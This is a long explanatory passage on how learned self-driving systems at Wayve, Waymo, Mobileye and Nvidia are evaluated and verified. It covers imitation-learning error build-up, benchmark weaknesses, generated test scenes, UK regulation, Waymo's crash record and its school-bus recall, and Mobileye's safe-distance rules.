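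Wayve's other plans include Nissan Leaf taxis in Tokyo before the end of 2026 and possible Level 4 robotaxis with Stellantis and Uber, according to IoT Insider. Only at Level 4 would Wayve have to show that the car is safe without a human supervising it. Kaity Fischer, a Wayve vice-president, gave CNN no firm date in June for removing the supervisors.

### What is public about the system

Wayve trains one large base model on data from many vehicles and countries, then adapts it to each customer's sensors and computer. Kendall estimates that the base model accounts for more than 99% of the cost and effort. In *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg*, the engineer Jürgen Dickmann (2025) describes a ride near Stuttgart in a test car that had cameras all round, a front radar and no laser scanner. The car handled narrow streets, a zebra crossing and the motorway well, on a morning without rain, snow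 or low-sun glare.

In a July 2026 Reuters article, republished by TimesLIVE, Shirouzu wrote that Wayve's driving engine produces a safety map of the unfolding traffic situation and identifies safe paths for the vehicle. Neither Wayve's executives nor Reuters explained in the article how the map affects the driving.

If the car can only follow paths that the map marks as safe, engineers can test whether the map rules out dangerous ones. For example, they could place a pedestrian 15 metres ahead in a simulator and check that the map excludes every path through her. But if the map is a by-product, like the auxiliary outputs of Tesla's network, the car could hit her even if the map is correct. Even a map that limits the car's path adds little protection if the network uses the same learned features to draw the map and to drive, because it would probably miss the same pedestrians in both tasks.

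In place of module tests, Wayve relies on supervised driving, simulated tests, and checks that its data cover the conditions the car will meet. Fischer told CNN that supervised rides help the company build a safety case with "a strong track record" (Ziady, 2026, *Uber and Wayve team up to launch driverless cars in London*). The London trial is too small to provide that record. If 15 cars each drive 150 miles a day, they cover about 820,000 miles in a year, roughly a fifth of the four million injury-free miles needed to show, by the 3/n rule, that their injury rate is no higher than the American rate. The supervisors will also prevent some crashes, so Wayve will learn more from takeovers than from crash counts, if it can work out what the car would have done had the supervisor not intervened.

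### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

Because road miles are scarce, most testing has to use recordings or simulation. In open-loop evaluation, engineers show the network a recorded drive and measure how far its planned path is from the one the human driver took. The network's output doesn't affect the next image, which comes from the recording. In closed-loop evaluation, the car or a simulator carries out the plan, so the next image shows the view from where the plan took the car.

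The difference matters because small errors can build up. Suppose a network steers half a degree too far to the right at 50 km/h. In open-loop evaluation, each plan starts from the human driver's position, so the error stays small, at about 12, 24 and 36 centimetres after one, two and three seconds. In closed-loop evaluation, the car itself drifts, and after five seconds it is 60 centimetres off course. A network that has learned to recover will steer back, but one trained only on good driving has had few examples from that position, so its next error may be larger.

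Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each decision while the car is in situations like those in its training data, and T the number of decisions in a drive. In the worst case, one mistake takes the car into unfamiliar situations where every later decision is wrong too. A mistake at decision t then costs T − t + 1 wrong decisions, so the expected total is at most

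ε · [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε · T(T + 1)/2

For a network that makes ten decisions a second, T is 600 over a one-minute drive. If its error rate ε is one in 10,000, the expected number of wrong decisions is 0.06 when the car always recovers at once. In the worst case it is about 18, and doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples that number. Open-loop evaluation measures ε but can't show which case applies.

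The usual remedy is to train on situations the network itself gets into. In 2011 Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed letting the network drive, asking an expert what to do in each situation it reached, and adding the answers to the training data. Under certain conditions, the expected number of mistakes then grows in proportion to T rather than its square. The altered images in Nvidia's 2016 project were a simple approximation of this. The corrections by Wayve's first safety driver also came from situations the car had reached by its own driving.

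### Causal confusion

A network can also predict the driver's actions from the wrong cues, which De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine call causal confusion in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). In their example, a network is trained on images that include a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light, but on the road it fails to brake, because the light comes on only once the car is braking. An identical network trained with the dashboard hidden drives better, even though it has less information.

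They tested the idea on video games by adding the player's previous move to the image. Networks trained with and without this addition both predicted an expert's moves almost perfectly on recordings not used in training. But the networks given the previous move needed many more examples to play well, or never played as well as the expert.

A driving network can make this mistake even without a dashboard light, because the car's motion shows what the driver is already doing. An example is a hypothetical 20-second recording, at ten images a second, based on the pedestrian at the crossing. The driver holds 50 km/h for ten seconds, brakes for five when the pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead, waits for three and accelerates for two. Two networks can be compared on these 200 images.

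| | Repeats what the car is already doing | Uses the cameras but reacts half a second late |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions on the recording | 3, one at each change | 15, five at each change |
| Open-loop score | 98.5% | 92.5% |
| Closed-loop result | Never brakes and hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h | Stops five metres short, braking at about 3.4 m/s² |

The network that hits the pedestrian has the better open-loop score. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't change the ranking, because drivers are usually still doing what they were doing a tenth of a second earlier. Engineers could give extra weight to the moments when the driver changes action, but they would first have to know which moments matter.

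### The nuScenes planning test

Researchers found this weakness in the nuScenes planning test, the one they used most to compare end-to-end planners. nuScenes is a public collection of 1,000 twenty-second drives in Boston and Singapore. The open-loop test compares a planned path of up to three seconds with the human driver's path and counts how often the plan would have hit something. UniAD's collision rates come from this test.

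In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), Zhai, Feng and colleagues tested a small network that received no camera images or laser data, only the car's own past path, speed, acceleration and a rough command such as "turn left". Its average distance from the human path was about 20% lower than that of planners that used cameras. The camera-based planners still had fewer collisions, so camera input did help, but the benefit hardly showed in average distance, the measure that most papers emphasised.

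In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024), Li, Yu and colleagues concluded that planners that receive the car's speed rely mainly on it and underuse what the cameras show. In about three-quarters of the nuScenes data, the car is driving straight on. A car moving straight at 10 metres per second will usually be about 30 metres further along in three seconds, so a planner can predict its position without the cameras.

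Several newer tests avoid the problem. NAVSIM, which Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes scenes that a car could handle by simply holding its speed. It then simulates each plan for four seconds and scores it:

score = N · D · (5P + 5M + 2C)/12

N is 1 if the car causes no collision, and D is 1 if it stays on the drivable surface. If either is zero, the score is zero. P stands for progress, M for keeping enough time to avoid a collision, and C for comfort. A network given only the car's own motion scored about 66 out of 100, while one using cameras and laser data scored 84. NAVSIM is only partly closed-loop, because other road users keep to their recorded paths and the network receives no new images as the car moves.

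Bench2Drive, by Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024), is a fully closed-loop test in which networks drive 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, each built around a situation such as a cut-in or a pedestrian stepping out. UniAD completed 16% of the routes. TCP, a simpler network trained partly by an expert program with perfect information about the scene, completed 30%, even though it had the larger open-loop error. Its plans were on average 1.70 metres from the recorded path, compared with 0.73 metres for UniAD. The network given only the car's own motion completed none of the routes.

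### Generated test scenes

CARLA's streets are computer graphics, and a network trained on real camera footage may behave differently there. Wayve instead generates video with world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will change, including in response to the car's actions. Tesla's simulator works in a similar way.

Wayve uses a world model to generate crashes because real ones are rare. According to Wayve figures that ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported at the launch of the GAIA-2 world model, American drivers crash about once every 535,000 miles, and 0.064% of crashes involve hitting a tree. At those rates, a test fleet would drive about 840 million miles for each collision with a tree, but engineers can generate as many as they want with a world model.

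Russell, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *GAIA-2*, describe how the model works. An encoder compresses 24 video frames into three small grids of numbers, 384 times fewer values than the original. The main network, with 8.4 billion parameters, works entirely on these grids. During training it receives a mixture of real compressed video x and random noise z:

x(s) = s · x + (1 − s) · z, with s between 0 and 1

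The model learns to use this mixture to predict x − z, the direction from the noise to the real video. To generate a scene, it starts from pure noise and moves step by step in the direction it predicts. A decoder then turns the result back into video for up to five cameras.

Engineers can use further inputs to set the car's speed and the curvature of its path; the position and size of other road users; the country, weather and time of day; and features such as lanes, crossings and traffic lights. They can also edit part of an existing recording. For example, an engineer could add a pedestrian to an empty crossing on a real street, then repeat the test at dusk and in rain.

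In a closed-loop test, the driving network's commands would set the speed and curvature, GAIA-2 would generate the next images, and the driving network would respond to those images. GAIA-2's own errors can also build up, because it produces later frames from earlier generated ones. It learned mostly from people driving competently, so it has few examples of what follows a dangerous swerve, which a safety test needs it to show.

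GAIA-3 followed in December 2025, with 15 billion parameters and ten times as much training data. According to *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025), the model can turn recorded scenes into dangerous ones, show the same scene through another vehicle's cameras, and vary a scene's appearance in a controlled way.

### Checking the realism of the generated scenes

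Generated video that looks right to a person can still mislead a driving network. The survey *World Models* (2026) lists how far photorealism improves planning as an open question. A more relevant check is whether the network drives the same way in simulation as on the road. Engineers can regenerate a real drive and compare the network's braking on the real and generated images. They can also test several versions of the network in both settings to see whether the versions that fail more often in one also fail more often in the other.

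Wayve says that early studies found GAIA-3's results closely mirrored real driving, and that the rate of rejected synthetic tests fell fivefold. James's report gives no measure of how close the match was. A fivefold fall could mean from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%, and a test that nobody rejected can still be wrong in a way that matters to the network. Wayve and the University of Warwick are studying the problem in DriveSafeSim, a government-funded project to validate generated scenes for safety evaluation. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) concludes that no existing benchmark is an adequate basis for policymakers to judge world models in safety-critical use.

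Such checks work best for ordinary driving, where there is plenty of real footage to compare. Engineers can use dummies on a track to stage a few cases of a child running out between parked cars, but they can't collect thousands of real ones. The simulator's results are therefore hardest to confirm in the situations where Wayve most needs it.

Another problem is that tests generated with GAIA-2 may not be independent of the driving network. GAIA-2 can take as input a scene summary from an internal Wayve model trained on driving, and engineers use a learned detector to locate other road users for its training. If both the detector and the driving network miss people in wheelchairs, the generated tests may contain few convincing wheelchair users, and the car may pass every test. Kendall named measurement as a key area for research, including a simulator that closes the gap to the real world,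 and agreed with the saying that a perfect simulator would mean self-driving was solved. If so, proving the simulator accurate enough could be as hard as proving the car safe.

Road tests of new networks often cover very little distance. OpenDriveLab's *World Engine* reports that a driving system used in a Chinese production car had 45.5% fewer simulated collisions on a test platform with more than 10,000 scenarios. The road test covered about 200 km without a takeover, which is compatible with a true rate as high as one takeover every 67 km, so nearly all the evidence of improvement came from the simulator.

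### The dataset-coverage framework

Even an accurate simulator covers only the situations that engineers put into it. Wayve and the University of Warwick have developed OASISS, a framework for finding what is missing from training and test data. Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes three steps.

1. Completeness. Assessors compare the data with the operational design domain and also with the conditions in the place where the car will drive. If the makers don't intend the car to drive in snow but plan to use it in London, where it occasionally snows, the data should still include snow. The car has to do something safe when the weather changes during a trip.

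2. Representativeness. Assessors check whether conditions appear about as often in the data as they do in the area. If it rains during 10% of driving hours and only 1% of the scenes contain rain, the framework would expose the gap.

3. Acceptability. The developer explains why any remaining gaps don't make the car unsafe and gives evidence. For snow, it might show that the car detects the first flakes and pulls over, or that the operator suspends the service when the forecast includes snow.

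This restores some traceability for a whole driving network, much as the requirements on SMIRK's images did on a smaller scale. An assessor can notice that the data contain no snow, for example, without understanding the network.

The university's claim that the framework will determine whether a system is safe enough for the road goes too far, because complete data don't show that the network learned the right thing from them. The network that repeated the car's previous action could have done so even if its training data had covered every kind of weather. Coverage is also hard to define once conditions combine. Ten conditions with five values each make about 9.8 million combinations, and someone has to decide which ones matter. Data that match the real frequency of events contain very few of the rare ones that kill people, so a developer needs a separate set of tests that deliberately over-represents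 them.

The partners aren't independent of each other either. Innovate UK Business Connect's *DriveSafeAI* names Wayve as the lead organisation of the £1.9 million project behind the framework. A developer's knowledge helps in designing such a framework, but a regulator would want someone else to apply it.

### The Automated Vehicles Act and the London permits

The British government will have to decide whether evidence of this kind is enough. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, it can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if the vehicle can travel "safely and legally" without a person monitoring it. The Act defines this as driving to an acceptably safe standard with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. Ministers must set out safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take responsibility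 for how each authorised vehicle drives.

These requirements cover how the vehicle drives, not how its software is structured, so a network without modules needs no exemption. They also allow for some failures, unlike the fixed limits in UN Regulation 171 that RDW's officials found hard to apply to such networks. But compliance with the Act is hard to measure. "Careful and competent" is a higher standard than the average driver, whose record includes drunk and distracted driving, and national crash statistics don't separate out careful drivers. Regulators will also have to decide how low the risk of running a red light must be.

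The government said in 2025 that it expected the full scheme to take effect in the second half of 2027. Part 5 of the Act, on permits for passenger services, came into force on 15 May 2026. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency runs the permit scheme, which allows trials without a safety driver. A service in London also needs TfL's consent.

Wayve and Uber didn't use this route. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that TfL licensed their cars as private hire vehicles, like ordinary minicabs. The law therefore requires a licensed driver in the driver's seat, who remains legally responsible for the whole journey. In early September no operator had completed the first stage of the permit process in London, and TfL said none had begun it. By October TfL hadn't published its guidance on when it would consent.

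That month, a committee of the city's elected assembly said it was unconvinced that safety results from American cities would apply to London's roads. The London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) also describes evidence of hesitant cars and unexpected manoeuvres, and asks the government to give TfL the power to license these services. The trade association techUK replied that the committee had underrated a proven technology and the national safeguards. It argued that self-driving cars would remove the human error that contributes to 88% of crashes. That figure doesn't account for new errors the software would introduce, and Wayve's evidence has to establish how many there would be.

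### Doubts from Nissan and outside experts

Nissan has to judge Wayve's system for itself before the Elgrand goes on sale. Its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, told Reuters that the system is the "most advanced" but that it is "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions". His team is still assessing it closely. A carmaker usually gives a supplier detailed requirements and checks the delivered part against them, but with Wayve's system Nissan can set and check requirements only for the car's overall behaviour. It could at least keep a set of closed-loop tests secret from Wayve and run them on every new version.

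Siddartha Khastgir, the Warwick professor who presented OASISS to UN regulators, expects end-to-end systems to be faster to develop and deploy than traditional ones. Although he is Wayve's research partner, he told Reuters, "I wouldn’t say that one technology is safer than the other." Philip Koopman, who worked on UL 4600, described Wayve's way of handling unusual situations as one of several approaches that may succeed. He expects that deploying driverless cars safely across the United States will take at least a decade and probably new inventions.

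## Waymo's learned driver with separate safety checks

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, while Wayve's taxis in London still carry a supervisor. Waymo has also moved towards end-to-end learning, but its software still produces readable lists of objects and lanes, and a separate layer checks each path the software proposes.

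### From specialised models to a foundation model

In its early years, Waymo used many specialised models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to recognise when a traffic light turned green. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this "modular spaghetti" and says it becomes unmaintainable at scale. In 2024 the company's head of research, Drago Anguelov, proposed a Waymo foundation model, a large model that the company would train once and adapt to several tasks (Waymo, 2024).

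In the same year, Waymo's researchers published EMMA, an experimental driving model built on Google's general-purpose model Gemini. EMMA took in camera images, along with the route and the car's recent motion as text, and output its planned path as coordinates, also in text. It could also list the objects and lanes it detected. But it couldn't use radar or lidar (laser measurement of distance), handled only a few images at a time and needed a lot of computing power. In *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, Yoshida asked whether the company had begun deploying EMMA. A spokesperson replied that "pure E2E models aren't enough" to guarantee safety and performance at scale.

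Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the current design. An encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It outputs objects and their attributes, as well as embeddings (vectors of learned numbers with no fixed meaning). A second, slower network, trained using Gemini, looks for unusual situations in the camera images. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lanes are clear, this network can signal that the car should turn around. A decoder uses both networks' outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate paths for the car, which the validation layer then checks.

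Like UniAD, Waymo's model consists of modules that are all trained together. The decoder receives the embeddings as well as the objects, so the object list is an incomplete record of what influenced the path, as it is in UniAD. But Waymo's readable outputs have more uses than UniAD's. The company uses them to check paths while the car is moving, build simulated scenes and score how well the software drives.

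The full model is too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce its behaviour. The student model drives the car, and tests of the full model can't show that the student copied the right behaviour in rare situations.

### How independent the checks are

Waymo describes its validation layer as independent. According to its August 2026 post, a "separate, AI-based safety system" checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision. The layer uses reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI", so an engineer couldn't review it just by reading a list of rules. Reuters had reported in July that Waymo also relies on hand-written code and maps (TimesLIVE). The two accounts are compatible, since a learned component could estimate a path's risk and ordinary code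 could compare it with a fixed limit. Waymo hasn't explained how it divides the work between learned components and code.

Waymo also hasn't said whether its validation layer detects road users for itself. It wrote in 2025 that the decoder produces signals for validating paths, and that the foundation model's object list makes validation possible. If the layer depends on that list and the encoder misses a pedestrian, the car could plan a path through her and the layer would have no record of her to check the path against. A layer with its own perception might catch the mistake. Either kind of layer can catch an unsafe path near a pedestrian the encoder did detect.

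Waymo tests its driving software off public roads with a simulator and an automated "Critic" that flags bad driving. Waymo warns that without a good Critic the driving software "risks 'grading its own homework'". But Waymo adapts the driving software, the simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model, so all three may share its blind spots. Wayve's driving network and generated tests may have a similar problem. Waymo also gets some evidence outside these three systems from rider and public reports, crashes and citations.

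### The dispute over "end-to-end"

Waymo told Reuters in July 2026 that "end-to-end models aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale". A month later, Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice-president of onboard software, said in an interview that Waymo had found pure end-to-end systems could not meet its safety bar at its operating scale. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), which reported the interview, points out that the safety standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt also favour the company with the longest record.

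Thirumalai gave no figures from Waymo's trials. The claim would be easier to assess if Waymo published how often the validation layer rejects a path, and how many of the rejected paths lead to a crash in simulation. If the layer almost never rejects a path, or mostly rejects harmless ones, it adds little to the safety of the learned driver. If it regularly prevents crashes, that would be strong evidence against deploying such a driver without one.

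Outsiders have also disagreed about what Waymo's cars were running. In 2025 Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told Yoshida that videos of Waymo cars turning into oncoming traffic made her suspect that the company had begun using end-to-end learning in a few cars. The videos don't prove this, because modular software can make the same mistake. Koopman had heard speculation about a switch and didn't know whether it was true, but he thought the question was "more likely to be when, rather than if".

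Part of the disagreement is about the term "end-to-end". Waymo trains its model end-to-end, but the model keeps readable outputs, and the system checks the network's path before sending it to the steering. More important for safety evidence, Koopman told Yoshida that a Waymo car built on end-to-end learning would be "a completely different vehicle", and that anyone who says the old safety data carry over "is making a really suspect claim". Waymo's total mileage includes years of driving with older software.

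### The decision to release new software

Waymo decides whether each new version is ready using acceptance criteria set under its safety framework, not its crash record. The criteria cover the vehicle, its driving behaviour and the way the company operates the fleet. The safety case is the argument that this process is adequate and that the remaining risk isn't unreasonable. Waymo says it releases a version only once it has confirmed this through the framework.

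One of Waymo's tests compares its software's collision avoidance with that of a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and looking at the hazard. This standard is closer to the "careful and competent" driver in British law than to the average driver. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because humans had caused all of these crashes, the study can't reveal kinds of crash that only the software would cause.

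Waymo (2025) published its criteria for approving a release, and its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said he hoped this would help officials and the public understand what "safe enough" means. Outsiders can therefore assess the criteria, but they would need the results for each version to judge whether it met them. Waymo makes the approval decision internally, combining test results with what it calls "expert human judgment".

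### The crash record to June 2026

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It presented the latest results in September 2026.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
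| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag inflating in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The last column is calculated from the crash counts these figures imply. It uses the exact Poisson method, a standard way to find the range of rates compatible with a count, and treats the human rate as known. The range for serious injuries is wide because Waymo had only about three such crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58.

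The figures for human drivers come from police reports and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since crash rates vary widely within a city. This comparison is much closer than Tesla's, which uses the national average. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation.

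Police never hear about some injury crashes, so Waymo assumes that 32% go unreported and raises the human rate for any reported injury accordingly. This correction is uncertain because reporting differs between cities. Without it, the human rate would fall to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than that. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

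The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, and the human drivers include people who were drunk or in old cars. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly addresses the second problem by comparing Waymo's insurance claims over 25 million miles with those for cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than these newer cars, and 92% fewer than all cars. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also caution that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

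The results also vary by type of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections over the same distance, and Waymo had 15. For front-to-rear crashes, the figures were 169 and 88. In many of the 88, another driver probably ran into a Waymo car. Better software can't prevent all of these crashes, although a car that brakes unexpectedly can contribute to them.

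### One city and one software version

The combined record is strong evidence that Waymo's service, over its whole history, has injured fewer people per mile than the human drivers around it. The evidence for any one city is weaker. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, which its data page lists as a 100% reduction, but human drivers would have had only about two over that distance. By the 3/n rule, zero crashes is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22 there. Atlanta's figures for injury crashes of any severity are more informative, because Waymo had about seven and human drivers would have had about 56.

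Each software version has an even shorter record. Waymo pools the miles from all its versions because, it says, dividing them would make real differences harder to detect. It released one version widely in mid-September 2025 and began replacing it on 5 November. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at two million miles a week that autumn, or about 14 million miles over those seven weeks. Even with no serious-injury crashes over that distance, Waymo could conclude only that the rate of such crashes was below about 0.21 per million miles, which is the human rate.

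Deaths are rarer still, and Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to compare them separately. Its total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it combines miles driven by many software versions.

### School buses in Austin

The autumn 2025 release had a fault that could not have appeared in crash statistics because it caused no crashes. Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, when a school bus shows its red lights or extends its stop arm. Some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for the bus and then drove past while children could still be crossing.

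NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025, after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a bus near children who were getting off. By 20 November, the Austin Independent School District had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road (Austin ISD, 2025).

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The driving software includes features that keep the car from delaying priority vehicles, such as buses. These features had caused no such problem until the release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and moved it to clear the road.

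Waymo identified the first known case, from 22 September, through its own monitoring. Its engineers found the cause in October, and on 30 October its Field Safety Committee decided to release a correction ahead of the normal schedule. The update reached all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December the company's Safety Board, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, decided to make the update a formal recall.

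### What the structure contributed

This is a much more specific diagnosis than Tesla has given publicly for its cars that ran red lights. Waymo could name a change in prediction, the software's resulting conclusion that the car was blocking a bus, and the action that followed. The repair was equally specific and stopped the software from prioritising clearing the way over waiting for the bus. The developer of a single network could also have compared releases and found that the behaviour began in September. But without readable conclusions inside the network, the developer would have had trouble finding the reason and would probably have had to retrain the network on more examples of cars waiting for buses. The recall report doesn't describe how Waymo's engineers traced the fault, so the structure probably helped, but this isn't proven.

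The fault also shows a weakness in safety arguments based on testing each part separately. The priority-vehicle features behaved acceptably with the old predictions but dangerously with the new ones, so earlier test results for those features no longer applied. Finding the fault before release would have required testing the complete system with stopped school buses.

The recall report doesn't mention the validation layer. A car that had already stopped for the bus had presumably recognised it, so a rule against passing a bus with its lights flashing could have held the car in place. The layer may have had no such rule at the time, lacked the information to apply it, or allowed the path for some other reason. Waymo hasn't published which traffic laws the layer enforces.

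### Violations after the fix

After the update, the school district recorded more violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and another on 12 January 2026, bringing the total to 24, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Allowing for holidays, the rate since 20 November was about one violation per school week, compared with 1.5 before. Waymo said its performance had improved materially, but a difference this small could be due to chance.

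The fault in the recall was probably not the only one. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, while Austin alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said that some of the cars had not stopped before reaching the bus, which doesn't match a fault that makes a car wait and then move off. In early December he provided seven buses for Waymo to test with two of its cars for four hours. He told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

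The violation on 12 January had a different cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped for the bus and sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

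Changing the priority-vehicle features could not have prevented this incident. Waymo could stop remote staff from overruling the car about a school bus, or require a second person to confirm the answer. The logged question made the mistake easy to locate, but a single end-to-end network could also send questions to remote staff and log them. As the incident shows, Waymo's crash record reflects the performance of both its software and its remote staff.

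Waymo answered complaints about school buses by citing its low rate of pedestrian injuries, which doesn't measure how often its cars obey the school-bus law. The district said that about 98% of drivers who received a citation did not receive a second one. Comparing Waymo with those drivers is unfair to the company, because one person meets far fewer buses than a whole fleet does. Neither side published how often Waymo's cars and human drivers pass a stopped bus per encounter, which would settle the question.

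The district also asked Waymo to stop driving when children travel to and from school, and Waymo refused. Waymo later recalled 3,871 systems that could enter closed construction zones on freeways, and it restricted freeway driving while it worked on a correction (NHTSA). Narrowing the operational design domain in this way protects people before anyone has found the cause of a fault, and it works equally well for a system built as a single network.

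On 9 November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing whether the school-bus recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The review covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March. All 519 of Austin's school buses have cameras, so the lack of citations there is meaningful, but schools were closed for the summer for part of that time.

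## Written safety rules around a learned driver at Mobileye and Nvidia

Waymo hasn't published the rules its validation layer applies. Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, published a set of safety rules in 2017, with proofs of what they achieve. Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz have since built a car, the CLA, in which conventional driving software runs beside a learned driver and can take over from it. Both approaches aim to verify a smaller component that can overrule the learned driver, instead of verifying the learned driver itself.

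### Verifying the checker instead of the network

A runtime checker tests each proposed action while the car is moving and can block or replace it. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead and the network proposes to hold 50 km/h, for reasons nobody can trace. Using only the pedestrian's position and speed, the car's speed and the proposed path, the checker calculates that the car would hit her and applies the brakes. Engineers can fully specify this calculation, write it in ordinary code and apply the methods of ISO 26262 to it.

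Control engineers call a related arrangement the Simplex architecture. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to Mobileye's rules, cites work on using it to limit the spread of faults from unreliable components.

A checker's tests and proofs don't depend on the network's weights, so they still hold after the developer retrains the network. The checker may give more or less protection, though, because the retrained network may make different mistakes.

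If the network proposes p dangerous actions an hour and the checker fails to stop a share m of them, the car takes p · m dangerous actions an hour. If a network makes one dangerous proposal every 1,000 hours and the target is one dangerous action in 10 million hours, the checker must stop 9,999 of every 10,000 dangerous proposals. By the 3/n rule, engineers need about 30,000 stops without a miss to show this. They can feed the checker dangerous proposals of their own instead of waiting for the network to make them. But such tests measure m only in the scenes the engineers chose, and the network's real mistakes may cluster in scenes that are hard for the checker too.

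### Mobileye's five rules and the safe distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set out Mobileye's rules under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They don't promise that a car will never be in a crash, since a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway can do nothing if a neighbour swerves into it. Their aim is a car that never causes a crash and makes up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. They start from the duty of care in tort law, which obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and reduce it to five rules:

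1. Do not hit another car from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not take the right of way if others haven't given it.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

To make the first rule exact, they define a safe following distance by its worst case. The car in front brakes as hard as anyone can reasonably expect. The car behind takes a moment to respond, during which it may even be speeding up, and then brakes at no less than a set rate. The distance is safe if the two cars still don't touch:

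d = v_r · ρ + ½ · a · ρ² + (v_r + a · ρ)²/(2 · b_min) − v_f²/(2 · b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_min or harder, and the front car brakes no harder than b_max. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. In the worst case, the rear car covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s before it starts braking, then needs 21²/8, or 55.1 metres, to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16, or 25 metres. The safe distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres, which the rear car covers in about two seconds at 20 m/s.

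The result depends heavily on the chosen values.

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40 m |
| Rear car always brakes at 8 m/s² | 13 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 45 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 65 m |
| Response time of 1.5 seconds | 73 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because each one is an assumption about how other people drive. A higher b_max covers more situations on the road, but it makes the car keep a longer following distance. If b_max is infinite, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were stationary, and traffic can't flow normally.

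### What the proof covers

The proof works by induction. The rear car starts at a safe distance. If the distance becomes unsafe, the car must respond as the definition assumes, accelerating at a or less during the response time and then braking at b_min or harder. The distance was safe until that moment, so there is room to do this even in the worst case. The car brakes until the distance is safe again or it has stopped, and then the same reasoning applies again. The rear car therefore never hits the front car, as long as the front car never brakes harder than b_max and never reverses.

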